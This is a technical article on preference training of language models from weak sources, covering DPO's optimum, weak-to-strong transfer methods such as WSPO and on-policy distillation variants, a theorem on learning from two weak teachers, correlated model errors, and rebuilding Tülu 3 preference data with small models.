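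Pan and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from their theorem, that it is unreasonable to expect a student to write much better responses than the chosen ones. They point to the case in which $\beta = 1$ and the student's own reference model writes the rejected responses. Then $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels $p_R$, and the optimum is exactly C. In the example, this would lower the student from 60% to 50%. But the cancellation depends on using the student as R. If the student instead writes the chosen responses, as in Geng and colleagues' third experiment, and R stays at 40%, the formula gives 77% at $\beta = 1$.

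The same arithmetic applies to a useless trait. If C opened 50% of its answers by restating the question and R opened 40% that way, a student that did so 60% of the time would also move to 69%, 77% or 99%. The size of each effect depends on how much the generators differ on that trait, and they can differ far more in superficial habits than in correctness. Suppose C uses numbered lists in 80% of answers and R in 20%, and that list use is unrelated to checking. The odds of a list are then 16 times higher for C. At $\beta = 0.5$, a student that starts with lists in 20% of its answers would end with them in 98%, while its rate of checking would rise from 60% to 77%.

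### Why real training stops short of the optimum

With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a ten-point difference between the generators should make the trait almost universal, but real students typically gain a few points. The mismatch is even larger for the length-normalised loss, whose exponent is $T/\beta$ for a response of $T$ tokens. For a 500-token response with $\beta = 5$, the value in Tülu 3's best run, the exponent is 100, compared with 10 for ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.1$.

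One reason is that the optimal solution can be far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes each DPO update as a step directly toward that solution. In the example, reaching it at $\beta = 0.1$ means raising the probability of an answer with the check, relative to one without it, by a factor of about 58. Developers fine-tune with small learning rates for a few passes over the data, so training can end long before that. Many of the steps also partly cancel, because two in five of the informative pairs favor the answer without the check.

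Limited data changes the optimum. A long response almost never occurs twice, so the student cannot learn from counts how much more often C writes it than the other source does. The labels in the training set therefore never conflict, and a student that can memorise them keeps lowering its loss by pushing every margin toward infinity. More passes over the same pairs then move the student toward memorisation and away from the formula. Margins also grow without limit when the labels follow a rule without exceptions. In every pair of the bold-section test, the preferred response had three bold sections and the other had two, so no finite preference for bold text minimised the loss.

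A second theorem by Pan and colleagues holds that DPO does not change the probability of a response that cannot occur in the data. This would fit a model that stores a separate value for each response, like the one Won and colleagues tested. But a neural network shares its parameters across responses, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses outside the data. This sharing lets a student learn to check its work from answers it would never write itself, but it also prevents the student from matching every log-ratio exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that a real model can represent only a small part of all possible rewards. DPO's result is therefore a compromise that depends on which kinds of responses are common in the data.

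*Rethinking DPO* (2025) examines a related effect. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can both fall during training, and the lost probability then goes to responses outside the data. This can be desirable. If the student can write answers even more typical of C's strengths than C's own, the formula moves probability from the chosen responses to those answers. But the loss alone can't show whether the probability went to better answers or to degenerate ones.

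Blank and colleagues tested sycophancy, a model's habit of giving up a correct answer when the user objects. The log-ratio of the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variation among students, but a 22.5-fold difference between generators raised one student's rate only from 12% to 35%. The formula would give at least 75% at $\beta = 1$, though that figure is only a rough guide because almost none of the training data resembled the test conversations. These results suggest that the ratio predicts the direction of change much better than the amount.

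### Transferring a weak model's change

DPO has to infer the ratio $p_C/p_R$ from samples, but a developer who can run both generators can compute it exactly for any response. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (WSPO; Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to transfer preference tuning from a small model to a large one. The small model after tuning replaces C, and the same model before tuning replaces R. The ratio then reflects only what tuning changed, so whatever the small model lacked both before and after tuning largely cancels out.

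The procedure has three steps. The developer first tunes the weak model with any preference method. Next, the developer takes a set of prompts, each with one response, and computes how much tuning changed the weak model's probability of each response. Finally, the strong model trains to change its own probabilities in proportion, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{weak}}^{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{weak}}^{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right],$$

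where $|y|$ is the length of the response. The number $\gamma$ plays the part of $\beta$. At $\gamma = 1$ the strong model should copy the size of the weak model's change, and at $\gamma = 0.1$ it should make a change ten times as large on the logarithmic scale.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. They tuned the weak model on UltraFeedback with DPO and, for comparison, tuned the strong model directly on the same pairs.

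| Models (weak, strong) | Weak, before and after DPO | Strong, before | Strong, after DPO | Strong, after WSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 Instruct (1.5B, 7B) | 2.4, 4.0 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2 Base (1.5B, 7B) | 0.9, 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (1B, 8B) | 12.6, 11.2 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 |

In the first row, transferring the change in a model that wins 4% of comparisons raised a much stronger model's score by almost ten points. DPO on the same data did not improve the strong model at any of six values of $\beta$. The Llama row is more surprising, because the transferred change raised the strong model's score by nine points even though tuning had slightly lowered the weak model's score. Tuning did raise the weak model's score on AlpacaEval 2. A weak model's benchmark score is evidently a poor guide to how useful its change will be.

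The gains are mostly in a judge's preference for the student's open-ended answers. The Qwen2 Instruct student's scores barely changed on tests of knowledge and grade-school maths, though its truthfulness score rose from 41 to 47. The training signal also came partly from strong supervision, since GPT-4 had ranked the UltraFeedback responses that the weak model learned from.

Two further tests show that WSPO depends more on the ratio than on the text. In the first, Zhu and colleagues trained the 7B model only on rejected responses. Its Arena-Hard score, now given by a different judge, still rose from 34.4 to 40.3, compared with 45.2 when it trained on chosen responses. The responses mainly provide text on which to compare the two versions of the weak model. In the second test, the ratio came from the 7B model itself, before and after DPO. Under the formula, $\gamma = 1$ should reproduce the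 DPO model, and a smaller $\gamma$ should change the model more than DPO did. The DPO model scored 11.2, while WSPO scored 10.9 at $\gamma = 1$, 14.9 at 0.5 and 15.3 at 0.1. Most of the extra gain came from doubling the change, and increasing it another fivefold added only 0.4 points.

Zhu and colleagues say they cannot explain why the strong model improves so much more than the weak one. Part of the reason may be that they set the exponent $\gamma$ to 0.1 and so trained for an amplified change. The strong model can also already write better answers than the weak one, so the same shift in probability acts on a better set of answers.

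### Grading the student's own responses

WSPO compares probabilities on a fixed set of responses, which may differ from what the student would write. On-policy distillation avoids this by training on the student's own responses. A teacher model supplies its next-token probabilities at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. This is still imitation, so a weaker teacher can make the student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7B student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. After distillation from a 1.5B teacher that scored 51.3%, the student scored about 50%.

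Their alternative, Direct-OPD, keeps the student's own responses but replaces the teacher's probabilities with a ratio. The 1.5B teacher had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For each token that the student considers likely, Direct-OPD computes how much that training raised or lowered the token's probability in the teacher, and uses the logarithm of the change as a reward. A KL penalty keeps the student near its starting point. The ideal result has the same form as before,

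$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\text{after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\text{before}}(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. The same 7B student now rose from 56.7% to 63.1%. Two students from the Qwen3 family also improved, the 4B model from 72.5% to 77.6% and the 1.7B model from 48.3% to 58.3%. The 7B and 4B students had started ahead of the improved teacher, so neither could have gained by copying it.

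The transfer took about four hours on eight A100 processors, not counting the teacher's own training. In a comparison that includes it, Feng and colleagues trained a 1.5B model for 1,500 steps, which took about 160 hours on 32 processors, and then transferred the change to the 7B student. Direct reinforcement learning on the 7B model took about 320 hours for the same number of steps and gave a lower score.

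The reward becomes unreliable on text that neither version of the teacher would normally write. Both versions give each token there a very low probability, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be large but meaningless. Feng and colleagues found that a higher reward sometimes accompanied worse test results. They also found that training on longer responses could hurt. After 40 steps, a student trained on the first 2,000 tokens of its responses averaged 48.8% on two years of AIME, while one trained on 6,000 tokens averaged 45.6%. They suspect that the late parts of long responses are too unlike the text the small teachers normally produce. DPO on pairs has a similar problem, since a student better than both generators often writes answers that neither would produce.

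### Adding a weak contrast to the student

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (W2S-OPD) applies the ratio more directly, by building a teacher from three models. At each position, a model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. W2S-OPD takes the logits of a frozen copy of the student and adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the logits of a better and a worse small model. This is the same as multiplying the student's next-token probabilities by (better/worse)$^\alpha$, so $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. The student then learns from this teacher by on-policy distillation.

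The experiments covered three kinds of contrast with an 8B Qwen3 student. The scores are averages over four sets of competition math problems.

| Contrast | Better model | Worse model | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 14.9 | 17.0 | 51.8 |
| 4B model and 0.6B model | 14.9 | 1.7 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| 4B model with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9 | 14.9 | 17.0 | 18.4 |

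(The last row gives the 4B model's score without hints.)

The first row has the largest gain, but the better model there was far ahead of the student, so most of the gain could have come from imitation. Ordinary distillation from that model raised the student's score to 46.5. The extra 5.3 points are more interesting because they put the student ahead of its teacher.

The second row is the closest counterpart to delta learning with the size heuristic. Both small models were weaker than the student, and the difference between them did not come from further training, yet the student still gained 6.0 points. Nearly half of that gain came from one of the four problem sets, where its score rose from 9.0 to 20.1. Its average on coding tests rose by 1.2. The student ran with its long written-out reasoning switched off, so the contrast may have brought out skill it already had. The third contrast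 used only one small model, but its hints required correct solutions, which a supervisor may not have for the hardest problems.

The experimenters also varied the exponent. Performance on most benchmarks rose with $\alpha$ up to a point and then fell, and they chose 1.0 for maths and 0.75 for code. Those values correspond to a $\beta$ of about 1, whereas DPO often runs with a nominal $\beta$ of 0.1. If the same pattern held for preference pairs, a student that reached DPO's optimum at that setting would do worse than one that stopped early. WSPO's results suggest the opposite, since a nominal exponent of 10 worked best there, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how close the trained model came to that target.

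### When the ratio goes wrong

In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a case where the constructed teacher failed badly. They trained a 3B Llama student to answer questions about a passage, with an 8B model as the better model and a 1B model as the worse one. W2S-OPD cut the student's exact-match score from 54.2% to 3.4%, because the student had started opening its reasoning with the wrong tag, which the grading program couldn't read. The 8B model gave the wrong opening an average probability of only 1.25%, but the 1B model gave it a much smaller one. The ratio between them was therefore large, and the constructed teacher gave the wrong opening a probability of 71.1%. Even when the formatting error was ignored, the student scored 34.7%, well below its starting score.

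A dataset of preference pairs would probably have reduced this error. An opening that C uses about once in eighty responses would appear in few of the chosen responses, and a few examples change the student only slightly. Exact ratios give full weight to differences that would hardly show up in samples, including accidents of how the small models write.

Hou and colleagues' own method, cOPD, places a condition on the ratio. Among the student's sixteen most likely tokens at each position, training makes a token more likely if the strong teacher's probability for it is more than five percentage points above the student's and the weak teacher's is more than five points below. If the order is reversed, with the same margins, training makes the token less likely. Training leaves all other tokens alone. A token with a probability of 1.25% under the strong teacher can't be more than five points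 above the student's probability, so training would not have promoted the wrong tag.

On 173 competition problems, with sixteen attempts at each, a 1.5B student solved 69.4% at least once before training and 77.5% after cOPD. The strong teacher solved 75.7%, and the best method that used only the strong teacher reached 75.1%, so cOPD led them by about three and four problems respectively. On a larger set of olympiad problems, with a single attempt at each, cOPD scored 23.8%, compared with 15.1% for the best single-teacher method, but W2S-OPD scored slightly higher, at 25.5%. The results give some support to using a weak model as a counterexample. They are weaker evidence about learning from weak sources alone, since cOPD also requires a teacher that is better than the student.

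### What these methods need beyond text

All four methods require access to the inside of other models, at least to the probabilities they assign. Preference pairs require only the responses.

| Method | Requirement that preference pairs do not have |
|---|---|
| WSPO | A weak model's probabilities before and after preference tuning |
| Direct-OPD | A weak model's token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, and new responses from the student during training |
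| W2S-OPD | Logits from two small models and a frozen copy of the student, and new responses from the student |
| cOPD | Token probabilities from a weak and a strong teacher, and new responses from the student |

These requirements rule out generators available only through a service that returns text, and they rule out people, who have no token probabilities. The three on-policy methods also compare models token by token. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such matching normally assumes the models split text into tokens the same way, although newer methods can bridge the difference. WSPO compares whole responses and could in principle avoid this problem, but Zhu and colleagues tested it only within model families.

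Allspark transfers a weak model's skill through text alone. A small model is trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of reasoning in turns with a frozen copy of itself, and the frozen copy gives the final answer. A stronger model then replaces the frozen copy, with no further training. With a small model from the Inkling family, this raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, a much larger model from another developer, by 11.5 points on 96 abstract puzzles. Part of that gain may come from the procedure, which forces a final answer when the reasoning runs too long, because Kimi alone was not given that help. Since the strong model is not trained, both models must run for every answer. With preference pairs, the weak models write their responses once, and the student can then work without them.

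## A proof that the gap between two weak teachers can help

The formula for two fixed generators doesn't include quality, so it can't show when the difference between two weak sources points toward better answers. Geng and colleagues studied this question in a much simpler setting, where a student model sorts examples into two classes. Two teacher models supply the labels, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label. They proved that almost any two teachers of unequal accuracy can improve a student that is already more accurate than both, if the student has enough dimensions and training stops in time.

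### Accuracy as an angle

Each example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, which vary independently and follow the standard bell curve. A model $\theta$ is also a list of $d$ numbers. To classify an example, it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products:

$$\langle \theta, x\rangle = \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2 + \dots + \theta_dx_d.$$

The model's label is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Each list of numbers can be pictured as an arrow, and the sum is positive when the two arrows are less than 90° apart. The correct labels come from applying the same rule to one particular arrow, $\theta^*$, so a perfect model exists.

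A model makes a mistake only when an example falls on the positive side of one arrow and the negative side of the other. Examples are equally likely to lie in every direction, so the share of mistakes depends only on the angle $\varphi$ between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\varphi}{180^\circ}.$$

An arrow at 90° to the truth is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. The arrow's length has no effect on accuracy, so all arrows below have length 1. Each one then splits into a part along $\theta^*$, whose length $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle, and a part at right angles to $\theta^*$, which is the model's error. Geng and colleagues give the example of an 80% accurate student with teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate:

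| Model | Accuracy | Angle from $\theta^*$ | Part along $\theta^*$ | Length of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student $\theta_0$ | 80% | 36° | 0.809 | 0.588 |
| Better teacher $\theta_c$ | 70% | 54° | 0.588 | 0.809 |
| Weaker teacher $\theta_r$ | 60% | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |

### What remains after subtraction

For training, the student needs probabilities as well as labels. In logistic regression, the probability of label 1 is $\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$, where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The better teacher's label $y_c$ counts as chosen and the weaker teacher's label $y_r$ as rejected, and nobody checks either of them. The loss is

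$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big).$$

This is simpler than the DPO loss. It has no reference model, and a pair keeps its full influence however large the margin becomes.

To make a label $y$ more probable, training moves the student's parameters in the direction $(y - \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle))\,x$. The term with $\sigma$ is the student's own prediction. Preference training adds this step for the chosen label and subtracts it for the rejected one:

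$$\big(y_c - \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\big)x - \big(y_r - \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\big)x = (y_c - y_r)\,x.$$

The student's prediction cancels out of the training step. When the teachers agree, the step is zero. When they disagree, training adds the example to the student's weight vector if the better teacher's label is 1, and subtracts it if the weaker teacher's label is 1.

The average of many such steps has a simple direction. All the examples to which the better teacher gives label 1 lie on the positive side of $\theta_c$, so their average has a positive part along that arrow. In any direction at right angles to $\theta_c$, positive and negative values are equally common and average to zero. The average of $y_c\,x$ therefore points exactly along $\theta_c$. In the same way, the average of $y_r\,x$ points along $\theta_r$. Both averages have the same length, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$,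 however accurate the teachers are, so the average step points along the difference

$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r.$$

Training thus moves the student along the straight line $\theta_0 + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ measures how far it has gone.

The part of $v$ along the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, or 0.279 in the example. It is positive whenever the better teacher is more accurate than the other, even if both do worse than guessing. Many individual labels can still be wrong. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, they disagree on 44% of examples, and the better teacher is right in only 61% of those. The wrong pairs slow the student's progress toward $\theta^*$ but do not reverse it.

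### Useful signal and shared errors

Moving along $v$ also adds the teachers' errors to the student. Write $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the error parts of the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher. Geng and colleagues show that the student starts to improve exactly when

$$\kappa = \underbrace{(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)}_{\text{useful signal}} \;-\; \underbrace{\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle}_{\text{error that adds to the student's own}} \;>\; 0.$$

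The number $\kappa$ is the rate at which the student's $\alpha$ rises at the start of training. The useful signal is the gap between the teachers multiplied by a factor for how much the student has left to learn. That factor is 0.345 for an 80% accurate student and only 0.024 for a 95% accurate one, because a push toward $\theta^*$ hardly turns a vector that already points almost that way.

The other term measures whether training makes the student's existing mistakes worse. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the weaker one, so it increases the student's error if the better teacher's error points the same way, and reduces it if the weaker teacher's error does. Errors in unrelated directions don't affect $\kappa$, though they add up as training continues.

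The theorem states that if $\kappa$ is positive and $d$ is large enough, training with a suitable learning rate, batch size and number of steps improves the student with high probability. The guaranteed rise in $\alpha$ is of order $\kappa^2$. The proof first bounds how quickly the average training path can bend away from improvement. It then shows that with large batches and small steps, a student trained on random examples stays close to that path.

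### Why random errors rarely line up

Two random arrows in a plane often point in similar or opposite directions, but in many dimensions they are nearly always close to perpendicular. For two random arrows of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, $\langle a,b\rangle$ is a sum of $n$ products, each typically about $1/n$ in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The positive and negative products partly cancel, so the sum is usually about $\sqrt{n} \cdot 1/n = 1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. This is about 0.7 in two dimensions and 0.01 in ten thousand.

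If the teachers' errors are random, the harmful term in $\kappa$ therefore shrinks as $d$ grows, while the useful signal stays the same. A corollary makes this precise. Suppose someone draws the two teachers at random from all arrows with the given accuracies. Then $\kappa$ is positive with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever $d$ exceeds

$$d^* = 1 + 2\left(\frac{\alpha_0\,(|e_c|+|e_r|)}{|e_0|^2\,(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)}\right)^2 \ln\frac{4}{\delta},$$

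where $|e_0|$, $|e_c|$ and $|e_r|$ are the lengths of the three errors.

In the example, the fraction in brackets is $0.809 \times 1.760 / (0.279 \times 0.345)$, or about 14.8. With $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold is about 1,600 dimensions. Geng and colleagues give 2,000 as the number of dimensions above which at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student. Both numbers are conservative, because the formula allows for a larger overlap than random errors normally have. A calculation using the typical overlap instead suggests that just over 60 dimensions would be enough for 90% of pairs.

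Language models have billions of parameters, so the number of dimensions would not be a problem if the theorem carried over to them. It is much less clear whether their errors behave like random arrows.

### How much the student gains

The same formulas give the size of the improvement, which Geng and colleagues do not work out for their example. Suppose that the three errors are at right angles to one another. After training has moved the student a distance $\lambda$, its angle from the truth satisfies

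$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\sqrt{0.345 + 1.559\,\lambda^2}}{0.809 + 0.279\,\lambda}.$$

The denominator contains the useful signal, which grows in proportion to $\lambda$. The teachers' errors enter the numerator through $\lambda^2$, so they hardly matter when $\lambda$ is small but dominate when it is large.

| Distance $\lambda$ | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 0.08 | 80.2% |
| 0.16 | 80.0% |
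| 0.3 | 78.9% |
| 1 | 71.2% |
| No limit | 57.0% |

At its best, the student gets two more examples right in every thousand. Beyond a distance of about 0.16 it is worse than when it started, and if training never stops, it ends up below both teachers. The theorem's own stopping point comes much earlier, at about 0.015, where the gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point. (A proposition in the appendix gives the minimum gain as $\kappa/50$, which this example falls short of. The derivation beneath it leads to an amount proportional to $\kappa^2$, in agreement with the theorem.)

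The theorem guarantees a direction of improvement and a period in which the student can safely follow it. It doesn't predict gains of several points like those of Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The gain also shrinks quickly as the student gets better. With the same two teachers, a 95% accurate student could gain at most about 0.003 percentage points.

Several pairs of teachers could do more. When all errors are unrelated, the best angle that the student can reach satisfies

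$$\frac{1}{\tan^2\varphi_{\text{best}}} = \frac{1}{\tan^2\varphi_{\text{start}}} + \frac{(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)^2}{|e_c|^2+|e_r|^2},$$

which in the example is 1.894 + 0.050. Each new pair with the same accuracies and fresh errors adds another 0.050, since the useful parts of the differences add up while the errors partly cancel. Ten such pairs would take the student to 81.7%, and a hundred to 88.4%.

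Something similar happens in language models. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* trained an 8B student separately on reasoning answers from three pairs of weaker models, then merged the three sets of parameter changes. The merged model's average gain was 2.1 points larger than the best single pair's. But training the student on all the pairs together worked less well than training it on the best single pair. In the logistic setting, merging and joint training would give the same result, because a training step there doesn't depend on the student's current parameters. In a language model each step does depend on them, so the straight-line picture is at best an approximation.

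### Imitation in the same setting

Geng and colleagues point out that each teacher's labels can mislead the student when used alone, but their conditions make this unlikely for the better teacher. Training on that teacher's labels moves the student's arrow toward $\theta_c$. The student's own prediction no longer cancels, but it changes only the arrow's length. If the errors are unrelated, the student's accuracy first rises to 81.8% and then falls toward the teacher's 70%. Stopping imitation at the peak would thus gain 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for preference training.

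The proof therefore shows only that a gap between two weak teachers can be enough to improve a student. It doesn't show that training on pairs is better than imitation, or explain why imitation lowered the students' scores in the experiments.

Pairs have an advantage when both teachers share the student's mistakes. Let $\rho_c$ be the correlation between the better teacher's error and the student's, meaning the cosine of the angle between the two error arrows, and let $\rho_r$ be the same for the weaker teacher. In the example,

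$$\kappa = 0.096 - 0.385\,\rho_c + 0.452\,\rho_r.$$

If both correlations are 0.6, imitating the better teacher lowers the student's accuracy from the first step. But subtracting one teacher from the other cancels the shared error, and $\kappa$ rises from 0.096 to 0.137. Preference training could then raise the student's accuracy to about 80.6%, if the rest of the teachers' errors are unrelated.

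Training can do harm when the student shares an error with the better teacher but not with the weaker one. If the weaker teacher's error is unrelated to the student's, $\kappa$ becomes negative once $\rho_c$ exceeds 0.25, and the student gets worse from the start, even though the better teacher is more accurate.

Errors that the two teachers share with each other but not with the student also cancel. This cancellation does not change $\kappa$, but it reduces the unwanted movement in other directions, so training can continue longer. If the teachers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the student's best accuracy rises from 80.2% to 80.9%. If models from the same family tend to make the same errors, this may be one reason to take both generators from one family, as Geng and colleagues do.

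### What the setting leaves out

The proof assumes that every example has one correct label out of two, so when the teachers disagree, one of them must be right. But two language models can give different answers that are both wrong, and for many requests people disagree about which answer is better. In either case, the accuracy gap does not determine the direction of the difference between the teachers.

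The theoretical model also leaves out some ways training can go wrong, because it has a single arrow, while a language model's skills may depend on many directions in its parameters. A pair of generators may have a useful gap in maths and a harmful one in safety. The theorem applies to one measure of accuracy at a time, so an improvement on that measure doesn't rule out damage elsewhere. Curci and colleagues extend the idea of noise to include habits of style that always differ in the same way between two generators. More data from the same pair won't average these differences out.

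The loss in the proof also lacks a weight that DPO has, which is smaller for pairs that the student already orders correctly. A student trained with DPO therefore might not follow the straight line all the way to an accuracy below both teachers'. Still, the bold-section experiment shows that DPO can push a student far past any useful stopping point.

### Whether models share their errors

The random choice of teachers is probably the assumption furthest from practice. Language models learn from overlapping text and often go through similar later training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Its measure, CAPA, is zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and positive when they agree more often. CAPA uses the models' probabilities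 for each option and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was steeper among models tuned to follow instructions than among those without that tuning. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern even between models from different companies. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random.

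Such figures do not translate directly into $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$. Some questions are harder than others, so models with unrelated weaknesses still fail together more often than they would by chance. This also happens in the logistic setting, because every model makes most of its mistakes on examples close to the true boundary between the classes. If two 92% accurate models had error arrows at right angles, their mistakes would still have a correlation of about 0.24.

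The mistakes of capable language models are correlated well beyond that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and recorded each one's mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, and the average correlation between their mistakes was 0.56. Adjusting for the difficulty of each pair of responses hardly changed the correlations between frontier models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports average correlations among fifteen frontier models of 0.46 on a mixed set of benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one.

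The evidence is more encouraging for a strong student with weak teachers. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges, which were right 89% of the time, and small open-weight ones, which were right 66% of the time. In the logistic setting, two models with those accuracies and unrelated errors would show a correlation of about 0.08, so the small models' mistakes looked almost unrelated to the large models', at least on this task. But choosing between two responses is not the same as writing them, and an 8B student is much closer to its 3B and 1B generators than a frontier model is to a small open one.

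Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity affects what a student learns. They trained three students of 7B to 9B parameters on labels from four supervisors of 1B to 3B, across fifteen language tasks. The students gained 7.4 percentage points on average, but they gained less from supervisors that were more similar to them, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

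These supervisors weren't weak in the theorem's sense, because Goel and colleagues had first trained them on correct labels. On average, they were 4.1 points more accurate than the students were at the start. Goel and colleagues left three other supervisors out of the main analysis because they were less accurate than the student on some tasks and made it worse on those tasks. The students also learned by imitation, without a weaker teacher to subtract. The experiment supports the idea that shared errors reduce what a student can learn from one supervisor, but it shows only a correlation.

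With two teachers, the effect on $\kappa$ depends on which teacher shares more of the student's errors. Equal correlations do no harm, and in the example they help. The trend that Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found is concerning because it suggests that a strong student will usually share more errors with the better teacher. In the example, $\kappa$ stays positive as long as the better teacher's correlation with the student, $\rho_c$, is below $0.25 + 1.18\,\rho_r$, where $\rho_r$ is the weaker teacher's correlation with the student. If $\rho_r$ is 0.2, $\rho_c$ can be as high as 0.48 before preference training does harm.

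## Training assistants without a stronger supervisor

In the controlled tests of general quality, weak pairs raised average scores by about one point or less. A larger experiment by Geng and colleagues produced gains of two to six points. They rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data without GPT-4o or any other model above 3B parameters, and the resulting 8B assistant scored as well as the one trained on the original data.

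### Rebuilding the Tülu 3 data with small models

The original data used 22 models to write the responses and GPT-4o to rate them. Geng and colleagues kept the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the roughly 271,000 prompts (264,806 after removing duplicates), and changed only the responses and their labels. For each prompt, one small model wrote the chosen response and the next-smallest model in its family wrote the rejected one, so relative model size replaced GPT-4o's ratings. Generating these responses took about 6% of the computation needed for the original pool.

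They built three datasets this way and trained the student on each with DPO. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Generator of chosen responses | Generator of rejected responses | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
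| Original Tülu 3 data | 22 models | 22 models | 63.0 |

The model trained on the best weak dataset performed about as well as the one trained on the original data, even though the weak dataset's chosen responses were worse. GPT-4o rated them 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the original ones. The weak-data model's average benchmark score was 0.4 points higher, which is too small a lead to count as an advantage, especially since Geng and colleagues kept the best of several training runs. The lead comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, and without that benchmark both models average 66.1.

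The experiment removed strong models from the preference stage only. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned during SFT from responses written by people and by GPT-4o, so the assistant still depended on strong supervision.

### Gains where the student was already ahead

The student's gain on MATH from the 3B Qwen pairs is not evidence of learning from weak data, because the generator was already far better at MATH than the student. One can make the same check for every benchmark and dataset by separating the tasks on which the student already outperformed the generator of the chosen responses from the rest.

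| Preference data | Benchmarks where the student led before training | Average gain on these | Average gain on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 7 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 4 | 2.6 | 8.1 |

Most of the overall gain from the two 3B generators is on tasks where the generator was already better. The gains on the other tasks are smaller, but all three datasets produced them.

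The clearest evidence comes from the weakest pair of generators. Before training, the student led the 1.5B model on nine benchmarks, tied on one and trailed only on MATH. Training raised eight of those nine scores. The student's GSM8K accuracy rose from 76.0% to 79.8%, although the two generators scored 66.2% and 39.2%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, its score rose from 46.8 to 52.1, and neither generator scored above 46.5. The student's final average was 13.5 points above the 1.5B model's, but it already led by 11.4 points before training.

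Some of the other gains depend heavily on AlpacaEval 2. The 3B Qwen pairs raised the student's score on that benchmark from 12.2 to 36.1, which accounts for more than a third of its total improvement. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gain drops from about six points to a little over four. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell slightly with every dataset, including the original Tülu 3 data.

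### Changing the labels, the student and the loss

To test the size heuristic, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs of 3B and 1.5B Qwen responses. Its labels matched the heuristic's on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the heuristic. Reversing about one pair in five therefore hardly changed the average, although TruthfulQA rose by 4.7 points and MATH fell by 2.0.

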